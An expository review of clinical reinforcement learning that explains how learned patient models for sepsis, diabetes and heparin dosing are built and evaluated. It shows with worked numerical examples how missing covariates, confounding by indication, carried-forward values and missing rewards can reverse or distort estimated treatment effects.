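# Trust in learned patient models for clinical reinforcement learning when features or rewards are missing

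## How a treatment policy is computed from a learned patient model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each decision changes the situation in which the next is made. Programs that play games or steer robots mostly learn by trial and error. Medical researchers can rarely use this approach because trying out an unproven treatment rule on patients is impractical and may be unethical, as *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) points out. Instead, they use hospital records to estimate how patients change after each treatment, and from that estimate they compute which treatment should come next.

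Much of this work concerns sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. When blood pressure falls, doctors give intravenous fluid and, if that is not enough, vasopressors, which are drugs that narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on the safety of such systems, reports hospital mortality of over 40% in septic shock and says the right balance of fluid and vasopressor is still disputed. Doctors have balanced the two differently across many thousands of patients, and researchers hope to learn from the records which choices worked better.

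A woman in intensive care has sepsis, low blood pressure and a raised lactate (a blood value that tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen). Her *state* is her current set of covariates, or patient features, which here are age, blood pressure, lactate and fluid received so far. The *action* is her treatment over the next few hours. A *transition model* gives the probability of each possible next state, given her current state and a treatment. The *reward* is a number that measures how good an outcome is, for example +100 if she survives and −100 if she dies. A *policy* assigns a treatment, or probabilities of treatments, to each state. The *behaviour policy* is the one clinicians followed in the recorded data.

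All this assumes the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and treatment. Riachi and colleagues call the assumption unrestrictive because an analyst can always redefine the state to summarise the patient's history. That is true in principle, but in practice the summary can include only recorded information.

### From counts to a policy

The simplest way to estimate a transition model is to count:

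T(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

Here N(s, a) is the number of times patients in state s received treatment a, and N(s, a, s′) is the number of those times that state s′ followed. As an invented example, suppose the records contain 500 periods that began in state A, low blood pressure with raised lactate. Doctors gave more fluid in 400 of them, after which the patient moved to a stable state B 240 times, stayed in A 100 times and died 60 times. Doctors gave a vasopressor in the other 100, and the counts were 70, 20 and 10. The estimated probabilities of moving to B, staying in A and dying are then 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 after fluid, and 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 after the vasopressor.

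To turn these fractions into a policy, the algorithm needs the value of each state, meaning the total reward that a patient in it can expect. The Bellman update supplies it:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states. R(s′) is the reward for reaching s′, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ is 1 and state B already has a value of 80, giving fluid in state A is worth 0.60 × 80 − 0.15 × 100 + 0.25 × V(A), or 33 + 0.25 × V(A). Giving the vasopressor is worth 46 + 0.20 × V(A). Starting from V(A) = 0, repeated updates give 46, then 55.2, then about 57.0, and converge to 57.5, where the vasopressor is the better choice. Without discounting, a value v on this scale corresponds to a predicted mortality of (100 − v)/200, which is about 21% here. Policy iteration, a closely related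 method, computes the value of a fixed policy in every state, changes the treatment in each state to the best one according to those values, and repeats until no treatment changes.

The calculation gives the same result whether the 100 patients given vasopressors resembled the other 400 or were healthier in some unrecorded way.

The same model can also simulate patients. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) describes how to generate one simulated course of treatment, called a roll-out. The computer draws a treatment from the policy for the current state, then draws the next state from the transition model for that state and treatment. It repeats this until the patient reaches an end state or a limit of 20 steps. For the woman in state A, the policy prescribes the vasopressor, and she moves to B with probability 0.70. A second roll-out from the same state may end in her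 death. The average reward over many roll-outs approaches the value that the Bellman update computes, apart from the difference caused by roll-outs that the step limit cuts short.

### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues applied this procedure to sepsis in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They took 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, an open database from a Boston hospital, and divided up to 72 hours of each stay into 4-hour steps. Each step had 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory values and drugs received. Almost no two patients match on all 48, and counting requires states that recur, so the researchers grouped similar data points into 750 patient states using k-means clustering, which sorts data into a chosen number of groups. They added two end states, for survival and for death at 90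 days. Five dose levels each of fluid and vasopressor (none, or one of four quartiles) gave 25 possible treatments. Survival earned a reward of +100 and death −100, and a discount factor of 0.99 made a late death count almost as much as an early one.

These choices leave little data for each combination of state and treatment. With 750 states and 25 treatments there are 18,750 combinations, and the training portion of 13,666 admissions, at about 14 steps each, supplies only about ten observations per combination on average. The researchers therefore dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times and confined the policy to treatments that doctors had given fairly often, which is a loose standard. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) report in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, that doctors had chosen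 the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the remaining 237 states, nearly a third, doctors had chosen it no more than 5% of the time. They also concede that 4-hour steps are coarse, a compromise between the available data and the speed at which patients change. Ji and colleagues note that a vasopressor shows its effect within half an hour.

The resulting policy gave less fluid than doctors did and used vasopressors more often, 30% of the time compared with the doctors' 17% in the hospitals where Komorowski and colleagues tested it. To show that the transition model fit the data, they ran 2.5 million roll-outs under the clinicians' policy. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and the average simulated course lasted 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42.

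That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If roll-outs start from the same mix of states as the recorded patients, and the counts are complete, a model built by counting transitions must reproduce the records' average mortality when run under the behaviour policy, however poor its states are. This is because the flows into and out of each state are the same in the model as in the records. The agreement therefore doesn't show what would happen under a different policy. Ji and colleagues, who rebuilt the system from its published code, found among other flaws that it predicted discharges of patients still on vasopressors.

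### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

Estimating how well a new policy would do from data collected under another policy is off-policy evaluation. One method, importance sampling, leaves the transition model aside and reweights real patients. Each patient's total reward gets the weight

ρ = product over all steps of π_e(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

where π_e is the new policy and π_b the behaviour policy. In the invented example doctors chose the vasopressor in 20% of the periods in state A. If the new policy always chooses it, a patient who received it gets a factor of 1/0.2 = 5 for that step, and a patient who received fluid gets 0 and drops out. With the true behaviour policy, and with every treatment that the new policy might choose present in the data, the weighted average is unbiased. But researchers have to estimate the behaviour policy from the same records, with the same covariates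 missing.

A major weakness of this method is that the weights multiply at each step. If 1,000 patients each spend three steps in state A, only about 8 will have received the vasopressor all three times. Each of those 8 has a weight of 125, and the estimate depends on them. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision, and a common formula for it is (Σρ)² / Σρ². Even if doctors agreed with the new policy 80% of the time, only about 44 of the 1,000 patients would have received treatment that matched it at all 14 steps. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias.

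The AI Clinician's researchers used the weighted form. They softened their policy so that it followed its own recommendation 99% of the time, which meant that patients whose treatment differed from the recommendation kept a tiny weight instead of dropping out. They built 500 models from different clusterings, kept the one whose policy had the highest 95% lower bound, and scored it on 79,073 admissions from a second database, eRI. The median value was 84.5 for the new policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. Jeter and colleagues objected in 2019 that a policy of giving no drugs also outscored the clinicians in most of their runs. Komorowski and colleagues replied that scoring such a policy discards everyone who received a drug and so keeps only the healthiest patients. They said this could not explain their own policy's score, because it gave extra vasopressors. They are right about how the no-drug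 policy gets its score, but the extra vasopressors in their own policy do not establish that the patients with large weights resembled those with small ones.

Fitted Q-evaluation estimates the new policy's value by regression, without importance weights. Q(s, a) is the total reward expected for a patient who is in state s, receives treatment a, and is then treated according to the new policy. The analyst first sets Q to zero everywhere, then computes a target for every recorded step. The target is the reward at that step plus γ times the current Q of the next state, averaged over the treatments the new policy would give there. A regression predicts the targets from state and treatment, the fitted function becomes the new Q, and the cycle repeats until Q settles. The estimate is the average of Q over the patients' first states, with the treatments the new policy would choose. The method belongs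 to a family that Riachi and colleagues call direct methods, which vary less from sample to sample than importance sampling but are biased. All recorded steps contribute, so the effective sample size does not collapse. However, where doctors seldom gave the treatment in question, the regression extrapolates, and the analyst has no drop in effective sample size as a warning. Doubly robust estimators start from a direct estimate and use the weighted patients to correct its error, so they again depend on effective sample size.

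### What the records can lack

Some covariates are missing for every patient, so there are no recorded values from which to estimate them. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of socio-economic status. Clinicians may know it and may give wealthier patients more expensive treatments, but the algorithm has no access to it. Such a covariate is a hidden confounder if it affects the patient's course as well as the treatment.

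Other covariates appear in the record only sometimes. Lactate is typical, because somebody has to order the test. Statisticians sort such gaps by what the chance of a missing value depends on:

| Kind of gap | Chance that the value is missing | Example with lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | The same for every patient | The laboratory drops a tube |
| Missing at random | Depends only on recorded data | The ward orders the test whenever charted blood pressure is below 65 mmHg |
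| Missing not at random | Depends on the unseen value itself, even given everything recorded | A doctor sees mottled skin, suspects a high lactate and orders the test, but charts no reason |

Values missing not at random, the last row, are the hardest to handle. Of two patients with otherwise identical charts, the untested one probably had the lower lactate, and a value borrowed from tested patients would then make her look sicker than she was. Chen and colleagues stress that imputation, the replacement of missing values with estimates from observed ones, assumes one of the first two kinds of missingness. Values missing not at random require further assumptions about how the gaps arose. The AI Clinician used imputation throughout its training data. It carried the last measurement forward for a limited time, then filled the remaining gaps from similar patients because the clustering algorithm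 did not accept blanks.

The reward can be missing too. The eRI database had no data on 90-day survival, so the AI Clinician study scored its policy there on deaths in hospital. A patient who goes home and dies on day 40 counts as a death under 90-day mortality but as a survivor under in-hospital mortality. A record that ends before the patient's course has ended is called censored. Chen and colleagues note that dropping censored patients generally makes the time to death look too short, because those who live longest are the most likely to have no recorded death. A missing reward can make the computed values wrong even where the transition model is correct for blood pressure and lactate. In the AI Clinician, it would also affect the transition model, because survival and death are states in that model.

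### Why researchers build a model, and what current ones look like

A policy can be computed without a transition model, because model-free methods estimate Q directly from recorded steps. Chen and colleagues favour explicit models in medicine because experiments on patients are out of the question, data are scarce, and prior knowledge of physiology can replace some of the missing observations. For example, the response of blood glucose to insulin in type 1 diabetes is partly known in advance. A model also produces roll-outs, which a clinician can compare with a real patient's course. Simulation lets an algorithm explore treatments beyond past practice, as some researchers claim, but the simulated response is based on the same records, so it is a guess by extrapolation where doctors never gave a treatment to similar patients.

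Newer systems do not use the 750 clusters. *medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) feeds a neural network the measurements, a mask that marks which of them are present, and the time since each was last taken, so the network can also use the pattern of testing. The network compresses these inputs into a latent state, a list of numbers with no fixed clinical meaning, and learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the treatment. Other components predict the reward, whether the stay continues, and the original measurements. The policy then learns in two phases, first from 50 steps of a real patient's course followed by 10 simulated steps, then from entirely simulated courses of 15 steps.

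Xu and colleagues tested this on 21,233 patients with sepsis and 21,595 on mechanical ventilation. Replacing the input module with an ordinary encoder and filled-in values lowered one importance-sampling score for sepsis from 0.19 to 0.14, which suggests that the mask and time gaps carry useful information. However, training only on model-generated patient courses scored the same 0.19 as the full two-phase method, so the phase meant to tie the policy to real patients made no difference to that measure. The estimated sepsis mortality of 14.25% should be treated with caution because it lies outside its own printed 95% interval, which begins at 14.6%. No patient was treated under the policy, and the estimate comes from matching the policy's expected return to a curve of mortality against return under clinicians' treatments.

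The paper has since appeared at KDD 2026, a data-mining conference. In their June 2026 review, *Medical world models*, Liu, Li and colleagues place it in the wider family of world models, which they define as transition models p(s′ | s, a) over states that may be latent. A full medical world model would construct the patient's state, simulate its course and use the simulations to choose among treatments, but they find that most current systems do only part of this. The systems nearest to a closed loop guide ultrasound probes or catheters, where the result of an action is visible within moments. For treatment decisions in which effects take days and doctors' choices depend on how ill the patient is, Liu and colleagues put the adequacy of the state first among the open problems. If the state omits something that determines what happens next, hidden confounding may drive roll-outs that look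 entirely plausible.

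## How a missing covariate reverses or distorts a learned treatment effect

Doctors tend to treat sicker patients more intensively. If the records omit some of the signs that made those patients look sick, a transition model compares treated patients with untreated ones who were healthier to begin with, and a helpful treatment can appear harmful. For example, suppose 1,000 patients share the same recorded state. Half are severely ill in a way that doctors notice at the bedside but nobody enters in the database, and the other half are mildly ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones.

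| Patients | Number | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 95 (95%) |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| All treated | 500 | 335 (67%) |
| All untreated | 500 | 400 (80%) |

Treatment raises recovery by 20 percentage points among the severe patients and by 5 among the mild. But a model that counts transitions cannot separate the groups, so it learns only the two totals at the bottom, 67% recovery with treatment and 80% without. If doctors treated all 1,000 patients, 77.5% would recover, and if they treated none, 65% would. The model therefore estimates that treatment lowers recovery by 13 points, when it actually raises it by 12.5. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

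### The weights behind the error

Let u stand for the hidden severity. As the records grow, the counted fraction converges to

T̂(s′ | s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a, u) × P(u | s, a)

where the sum runs over the values of u. This is an average of the true transition probabilities in the hidden groups, and each group's weight is its share among the patients who received treatment a. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, write the same average for any unrecorded context that doctors took into account. Planning requires something else. To predict what happens if everybody in state s receives treatment a, the weights must be each group's share among all patients in s:

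T(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σ T(s′ | s, a, u) × P(u | s)

The expression do(a) comes from the study of causal inference and means that somebody sets the treatment, regardless of what doctors would have chosen. Bayes' rule connects the two sets of weights:

P(u | s, a) = P(u | s) × π_b(a | s, u) / π_b(a | s)

They agree if doctors chose treatment a equally often for every value of u. In the example doctors treated 80% of the severe patients and 50% of patients overall, so the weight of the severe group among the treated rises from 0.5 to 0.8. When u has only two values, subtracting one average from the other leaves a simple product:

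error = [T(severe) − T(mild)] × [P(severe | s, a) − P(severe | s)]

The error in each group is therefore the effect of severity on recovery multiplied by the share of severe patients in that group minus their share of all patients. For treated patients it is (0.60 − 0.95) × (0.8 − 0.5), or −10.5 points, which lowers the true 77.5% to 67%. For untreated patients it is (0.40 − 0.90) × (0.2 − 0.5), or +15 points, which raises 65% to 80%. The error would be zero if severity did not affect recovery or did not affect the doctors' choices. Adding more patients does not remove it, because the estimates only get closer to the wrong average.

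Whether the sign flips depends on how strongly doctors base treatment on the severity they see. If they treat 60% of severe patients and 40% of mild ones, the model still estimates a benefit, but of 4 points instead of 12.5. At about 65% and 35% the apparent benefit disappears, and if doctors favor severe patients any more strongly, the treatment appears harmful. The error can also make a treatment look better than it is. If surgeons prefer fitter patients and operate on 20% of the severe and 80% of the mild, the model estimates a 38-point benefit from the operation.

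A policy computed from the 67% and 80% never treats anyone in this state. The model predicts that 80% of patients will recover under that policy, compared with 73.5% under the doctors' choices, but only 65% actually would. Ji and colleagues describe this mechanism in words, using "healthy" and "sick" patients. They point to sepsis studies in which the algorithm associated intensive treatment with high mortality and recommended milder treatment that doctors had rarely given to such patients.

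Testing the model on held-out data would not reveal this error. Among another 1,000 patients of the same doctors, 67% of the treated and 80% of the untreated will recover, just as the model predicted. The model correctly predicts recovery when these doctors choose the treatment, but not when a policy chooses without the information the doctors had. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) makes the general point that conditional distributions in observational data need not equal the interventional distributions that policy evaluation requires.

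Importance sampling fails here too. The recorded state omits severity, so the estimated probability of going untreated is 0.5 for every patient, and each untreated patient gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. The estimated recovery under the never-treat policy is 2 × 400 out of 1,000, or 80% again, with an effective sample size of 500, which is large enough to raise no concern. An analyst who could see severity would give the 100 severe untreated patients a weight of 5 and the 400 mild ones a weight of 1.25. The estimate would then be (5 × 40 + 1.25 × 360) / 1,000, which is the correct 65%, but it would look less certain than the biased estimate because its effective sample size would be only 320.

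The same condition applies to whole roll-outs. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review, notes that a roll-out closely parallels Robins' g-formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate the effects of treatments that change over time. Both chain together models of each step, and the g-formula yields causal effects only if the recorded history includes every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome. If such a factor is missing, the difference between two roll-outs may come from how doctors selected patients for treatment.

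### When the hidden covariate persists

A missing covariate can do damage even if it never influenced a doctor's decision. Suppose half of the patients are frail and have a 20% risk of dying at every step, while the other half are robust and have none. Everybody receives the same treatment, so there is no confounding. At the first step 10% of all patients die, and a model fitted to first steps learns exactly that. It then applies the 10% again and again:

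| Steps | Survival the model predicts | True survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 82% |
| 5 | 59% | 66% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% |

The model's estimate of ten-step survival is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%. True survival is about 55%, the average of 0.8 to the power of 10 (about 11%) for frail patients and 100% for the others. The model underestimates survival because frail patients die early. Only 12% of the patients still alive after nine steps are frail, so the real risk of death at the tenth step is 2.4%, but the model's estimate is still 10%. Surviving this long is evidence that a patient is not frail, but the recorded state, "alive", omits how long the patient has survived, so the Markov property fails.

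Fitting the model to all ten steps instead of only the first hides the problem but doesn't solve it. The pooled death rate is about 6.2% per step, which gives a ten-step survival of 53%, close to the true value. The AI Clinician's roll-outs similarly matched recorded mortality almost exactly. But the pooled model underestimates the risk of death at the first step, and over twenty steps it predicts 28% survival when the true figure is 51%.

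These errors can change a decision. For example, an operation might remove all later risk but have a survival rate of only 45%, for frail and robust patients alike. Planning with the model fitted to first steps would favour the operation, because the model predicts that only 35% of patients who wait will be alive after ten steps. In fact, 55% would be. The error occurs even though no doctor's judgement has distorted the data and every one-step prediction for newly admitted patients is correct.

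Riachi and colleagues suggest using a state that summarises the history, which works perfectly in a case this simple. If the state includes the number of steps survived, the model learns a risk that falls from 10% to 2.4%. The problem is harder when treatments vary, because the history then includes the doctors' choices, which may reflect other factors that nobody recorded.

P(u | s), the share of severe or frail patients in a state, is fixed at the first step but later depends on the treatments that brought patients to that state. For example, a policy that keeps more frail patients alive increases their share among the survivors. So if a persistent covariate is missing, there may be no single table of transition probabilities that is correct for every policy.

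### Simulations in which the truth is known

Researchers cannot check for such errors directly in hospital records, because the true transition probabilities are unknown. In a simulator they know these probabilities and can hide a covariate deliberately. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, did this with a simple model of sepsis. Each simulated patient has a heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and glucose level, each divided into a few categories. The treatments are antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. A patient goes home, for a reward of +1, only when all four vital signs are normal and all treatment has stopped. A patient with three or more abnormal signs dies, for a reward of −1. One in five patients has diabetes, which makes glucose more likely to fluctuate.

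Oberst and Sontag computed a good behaviour policy with full knowledge of the simulator, made it take a random alternative 5% of the time, and recorded 1,000 patients for up to 20 steps each. They then deleted glucose and diabetes from the records, estimated a transition model by counting transitions, and used policy iteration to compute a new policy from it. Where a treatment had never occurred in a state, they set the model's outcome to death, so the new policy used only treatments present in the data.

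Both weighted importance sampling and roll-outs from the learned model estimated that the new policy would do better than the behaviour policy. When Oberst and Sontag ran it in the simulator on 1,000 new patients, it did worse. The reason is visible in one simulated patient, who died in the recorded data after glucose had fallen dangerously low several times. The new policy would have stopped all treatment at that stage, and the learned model predicted a quick discharge in all five alternative courses drawn for this patient.

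The derivation above explains that prediction. In the data, patients with three normal visible signs whose treatment had just stopped were usually discharged. Low glucose was fairly rare, and the behaviour policy had access to glucose readings, so it would mostly have stopped treatment when glucose was normal too. The model attributed the discharges to stopping treatment. Restricting the policy to treatments with recorded examples did not prevent this error, because stopping treatment was common in that visible state.

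Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that they designed the experiment so that the new policy would do badly. Both the small sample and the missing variables hurt the policy's performance, and the experiment does not separate their effects. It does show that two different evaluation methods can agree on the wrong ranking, even when the analyst follows the usual procedure correctly.

In December 2025, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos simulated nine hours of intensive care to track how the error grows over time. Their model had four visible patient states, from stable to critical, and three intensities of treatment. Each patient also had a fixed low-risk or high-risk profile, representing factors such as frailty and other illnesses, that only the simulated doctor could see. High-risk patients received aggressive treatment more often than low-risk patients in the same visible state and responded less well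 to it.

The researchers fitted an ordinary transition model to data without the profile and rolled it forward under a fixed policy. They then compared the predicted share of patients in each state with the true share, estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes. The fit was good after one step, but the error then grew quickly and remained large for the rest of the nine hours. Because the hidden profile both influenced treatment and persisted, either mechanism or both could have caused the error to grow.

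It is less clear how much this hurt the resulting policy. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos also tested a version that corrects the reward by using earlier observations as proxies for the hidden profile. Its roll-outs were more accurate from the second step on, but its policy collected only about 1.4% more reward than the ordinary model's. A policy depends on which treatment ranks highest in each state, and a model can get most of these rankings right even when its probabilities are badly wrong. In the worked example with 67% and 80%, however, the ranking was also wrong.

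### Wrong signs in models trained on patient data

For a few drugs, the direction of the effect is beyond dispute, so a model that learns the wrong sign is easy to recognise. Insulin, which lowers blood glucose, is the clearest case. Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, trained two neural networks on six weeks of data from one woman with type 1 diabetes. One network used her sensor glucose, insulin and carbohydrate intake directly. The other first converted the insulin and carbohydrates into estimates of how much of each was still active in her body, using standard absorption curves.

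The networks were almost equally accurate on the last ten days of her data. The typical error at 30 minutes ahead was 21.4 mg/dl for the plain network and 21.7 mg/dl for the one with absorption curves. The researchers applied SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs, and found that insulin raised the predicted glucose in the plain network but correctly lowered it in the network with absorption curves.

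Learning the wrong sign for insulin's effect matters when a network has to recommend a dose. Prendin and colleagues used a rule that applied when glucose was above 180 mg/dl two hours after a meal. It chose the extra dose that minimized the squared distance of predicted glucose from a target of 120, plus a penalty that increased with the dose. If a network predicts that insulin raises glucose, every extra unit increases both terms, so the best dose is always zero. Over five periods after meals, the plain network never recommended any insulin, and the patient spent a median of 60.9% of the time in the healthy range, the same as without advice. With the other network's 30-minute predictions, the median was 80.7%. These outcomes come from a physiological simulation fitted to the patient's data, and five meals of one patient are a small test, but the wrong sign and its effect on dosing are clear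 enough.

Prendin and colleagues chose the woman because she recorded her meals carefully, so nothing was missing here. The network went wrong because she took insulin with her meals, in doses nearly proportional to the carbohydrates, so the data gave it little basis for separating their effects. A missing covariate makes this worse. Another person in the same dataset recorded only 31 of at least 141 expected meals. An unrecorded meal is a hidden confounder because it both leads to an insulin dose and raises glucose. The researchers warn that a model may then attribute the combined effect to insulin alone.

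Newer models still get the direction of treatment effects wrong. In *From Prediction to Practice*, Namazi and Shakeri (2026) trained several glucose forecasters on virtual patients whose insulin came from a simulated version of Control-IQ, a commercial system that adjusts an insulin pump automatically. They then changed the planned insulin for patients held out from training, kept everything else the same, and compared each forecast with the simulated result. When the background rate of insulin changed, several forecasters predicted the wrong direction of effect in more than 90% of cases. Several did better on the direction of effect for single larger doses, but the doses selected using their forecasts often still carried a higher simulated risk.

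According to Namazi and Shakeri, the likely cause is that the pump delivers more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so a forecaster may learn that more insulin goes with higher glucose. The forecasters had the glucose readings up to the moment of the forecast, but they also received the planned insulin for the following hours. In the training data, the pump had adjusted that insulin to later glucose readings that were not in the forecasters' input. A covariate can therefore be in the database but unavailable to the model at the time of the forecast.

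Hospital records lead to the same error without an automatic pump. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *FlatASCEND*, trained a model on the intensive-care database MIMIC-IV to generate a patient's next clinical events. They tested it by inserting a drug into 500 patients' histories and comparing what the model generated with and without the drug. Of ten drug effects with a known direction, the model got four right and four wrong, and the other two matched the circumstances in which doctors give the drug rather than what the drug does. Insulin again appeared to raise glucose, in this case because of confounding by indication, meaning that doctors give insulin to patients whose glucose is already high.

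Sainsbury and colleagues also scrambled the order of events in 200 patients' histories. This halved the rise in glucose that the model correctly predicted after steroids, but left the insulin error about as large as before. They conclude that the insulin error reflects a general association in the training data that does not depend on the patient's condition. The generated records looked realistic, but this kind of realism is poor evidence that a model has learned what drugs do. One type of event followed another at nearly the same rates as in real records, but simple baselines that ignored the patient's history did as well or better on such measures.

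In sepsis, the corresponding error concerns vasopressors. *TWICE* (2026), a paper on a simulated intensive-care patient, explains that a model may predict that blood pressure will fall after a vasopressor because doctors start these drugs when blood pressure is low and not recovering. The chart records blood pressure but often omits the doctor's judgement that it will not recover unaided.

The data can also omit a decision to stop aggressive care. When a dying patient and her family choose comfort care, doctors withdraw vasopressors even though she is getting worse. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) suspected that such cases mislead algorithms trained on the older database MIMIC-III. They tested a network that learns to imitate clinicians' doses and has no transition model, setting lactate to 15 levels and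 leaving all other inputs unchanged. At moderate to high lactate, the network reduced treatment to about 15% below its starting level, although guidelines call for more. A second network, which did not receive earlier doses as input and learned partly from rewards, steadily increased treatment by about 10%.

The imitating network did better on the usual measures. Its doses were much closer to the clinicians' doses, and fitted Q-evaluation gave it a slightly higher value (65.3 compared with 63.4). Ren and Liao plausibly attribute its behaviour to comfort care, but they had no labels for patients' goals of care to confirm this. The network could also copy earlier doses, so its response to lactate alone is hard to attribute to a single cause.

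In a transition model, unrecorded comfort care would have the opposite effect. When doctors withdraw vasopressors as part of comfort care, the patient usually dies soon afterwards. The model would therefore overestimate the risk of death after stopping the drug, and a policy computed from it would tend to continue vasopressors for too long. The AI Clinician's code, which Ji and colleagues reused, partly guards against this by excluding patients who received vasopressors, were off them at the end of the data window and died within 24 hours of that point. However, a patient who died two days after the window closed stays in the data, and her death still raises the estimated risk of stopping.

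## Measurements absent from parts of the record

Unlike the hidden severity in the earlier examples, which was never recorded, lactate is in the database, but only for the hours when somebody ordered the test. The analyst has to decide what to enter for the hours between tests.

Fleming, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2019), in *Missingness as Stability*, describe two reasons why measurements are missing from patient records. First, analysts divide a hospital stay into time steps that are shorter than the interval between tests. With 4-hour steps, a daily test leaves five of every six steps blank, and a test every 6 hours leaves a third blank. Second, doctors choose which tests to order. Intensive-care doctors often order an erythrocyte sedimentation rate, a blood test for inflammation, only when they suspect inflammation or infection, so a missing result suggests that they suspected neither.

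Either kind of blank carries information about the patient. Doctors test sick patients more often, so even mechanical blanks are more common among healthier ones. Fleming and colleagues cite an analysis of 272 common laboratory tests, which found that for 86% of them, the presence of the test was associated with survival, whatever the result. An analyst can use this information. If a doctor orders a lactate test because she sees mottled skin but doesn't chart the reason, the order is the only trace of her suspicion in the database. A model that includes the order has a little of the information that would otherwise be a hidden confounder.

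### How a carried-forward value credits the wrong treatment

Many analysts fill in a missing value with the last measured one and don't record that they did so. Suppose a drug given in the first 4 hours lowers a patient's lactate from 4 to 3, but the ward measures lactate only at 0 and 8 hours.

| Hours | Treatment | True lactate | Lactate in the filled-in record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Drug | 4 → 3 | 4 → 4 |
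| 4–8 | None | 3 → 3 | 4 → 3 |

A model that counts transitions learns from this patient that lactate stays at 4 under the drug and falls to 3 without it. The doctors' choice of patients did not cause this error.

The size of this error depends on how many measurements are missing. Suppose 100 patients follow this course, and 60 others with a lactate of 4 go untreated for one step and stay at 4, which a test confirms. If staff test 60 of the 100 treated patients at hour 4, lactate appears to fall in 60% of treated steps. The other 40 patients each add an untreated step with a false fall, so lactate also appears to fall in 40 of 100 untreated steps. The drug's effect then appears to be 20 percentage points, when it is actually 100. If staff test only 40 of the treated patients, lactate appears to fall in 40% of treated steps and 50% of untreated steps, so the drug appears to do harm.

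Longer steps contain fewer blanks, and a single 8-hour step would have recorded this patient correctly. But *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making* (Schulam and Saria, 2018) demonstrates a different error that longer steps create. In its simulation, only one value in five was observed, and treatment was more likely after low values. The researchers averaged the observed values within windows and fitted a model to the averages. When treatment depended strongly on recent values, windows of 20 or 25 original steps produced an estimated treatment effect with the wrong sign. Averaging had erased the low readings that prompted treatment, so those readings became hidden confounders even though the raw data contained them. A model that used each value at its actual time recovered the true effect. Schulam and Saria had fixed every other parameter at its true value,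 so the simulation shows that the bias exists but not how large it is in hospital records.

The 4-hour step has remained the convention. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, list 13 earlier studies, ten of which used only 4-hour steps. They ran the same analysis of MIMIC-III with steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Policies with 1-hour and 2-hour steps did best overall when the algorithm used one fixed estimate of the behaviour policy, but the pattern changed when a neural network estimated that policy during training. Sun and Tang scored the policies with weighted importance sampling, which doesn't test whether shorter steps gave more accurate estimates of the drugs' effects.

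### Absent tests and steady clotting in heparin patients

Fleming and colleagues looked for information in the blanks themselves. They studied 8,983 intensive-care patients at Stanford who received heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, between 2012 and 2018. Too much heparin causes bleeding and too little allows clots, so doctors adjust the dose to keep the patient's clotting time within a target range. At each check of the clotting time, the researchers measured how far it had moved between the previous check and the next one. They then compared checks at which doctors had also ordered some other laboratory test with checks at which they had not. Of 13 such tests, six showed significantly steadier clotting when the test was absent:

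| Laboratory test | Median change in clotting time, test absent | Median change, test present |
|---|---|---|
| Prothrombin time | 27.1 seconds | 35.4 seconds |
| International normalized ratio | 27.1 | 35.4 |
| Total bilirubin | 32.7 | 36.2 |
| Aspartate aminotransferase | 32.7 | 36.2 |
| Alanine aminotransferase | 32.7 | 36.2 |
| Erythrocyte sedimentation rate | 35.0 | 39.1 |

Some of these six findings overlap. Laboratories calculate the international normalized ratio from the prothrombin time, so the first two rows are identical. The next three tests all assess the liver, and doctors often order them together. The statistical test was also one-sided, so it could only detect steadier clotting when a test was absent. For platelet counts, the medians differed in the opposite direction, at 42.5 seconds without the test and 35.2 with it. Still, the liver results make clinical sense, because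 liver damage disturbs clotting times and a doctor who doesn't order liver tests probably isn't worried about liver damage.

The researchers then tested whether a policy would improve if it knew which values had been missing. They filled gaps by carrying earlier values forward, estimated the rest from other variables, and added an indicator for each variable, equal to 1 where the value was originally missing and 0 elsewhere. The reward was −1 for every check, to discourage long stays, with a further penalty when the clotting time was out of range. With indicators in both the policy and its evaluation, the estimated total reward under weighted importance sampling rose from −2.16 to −2.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 across five splits of the data. Three other versions of importance sampling also gave small gains, but none of the gains was significant.

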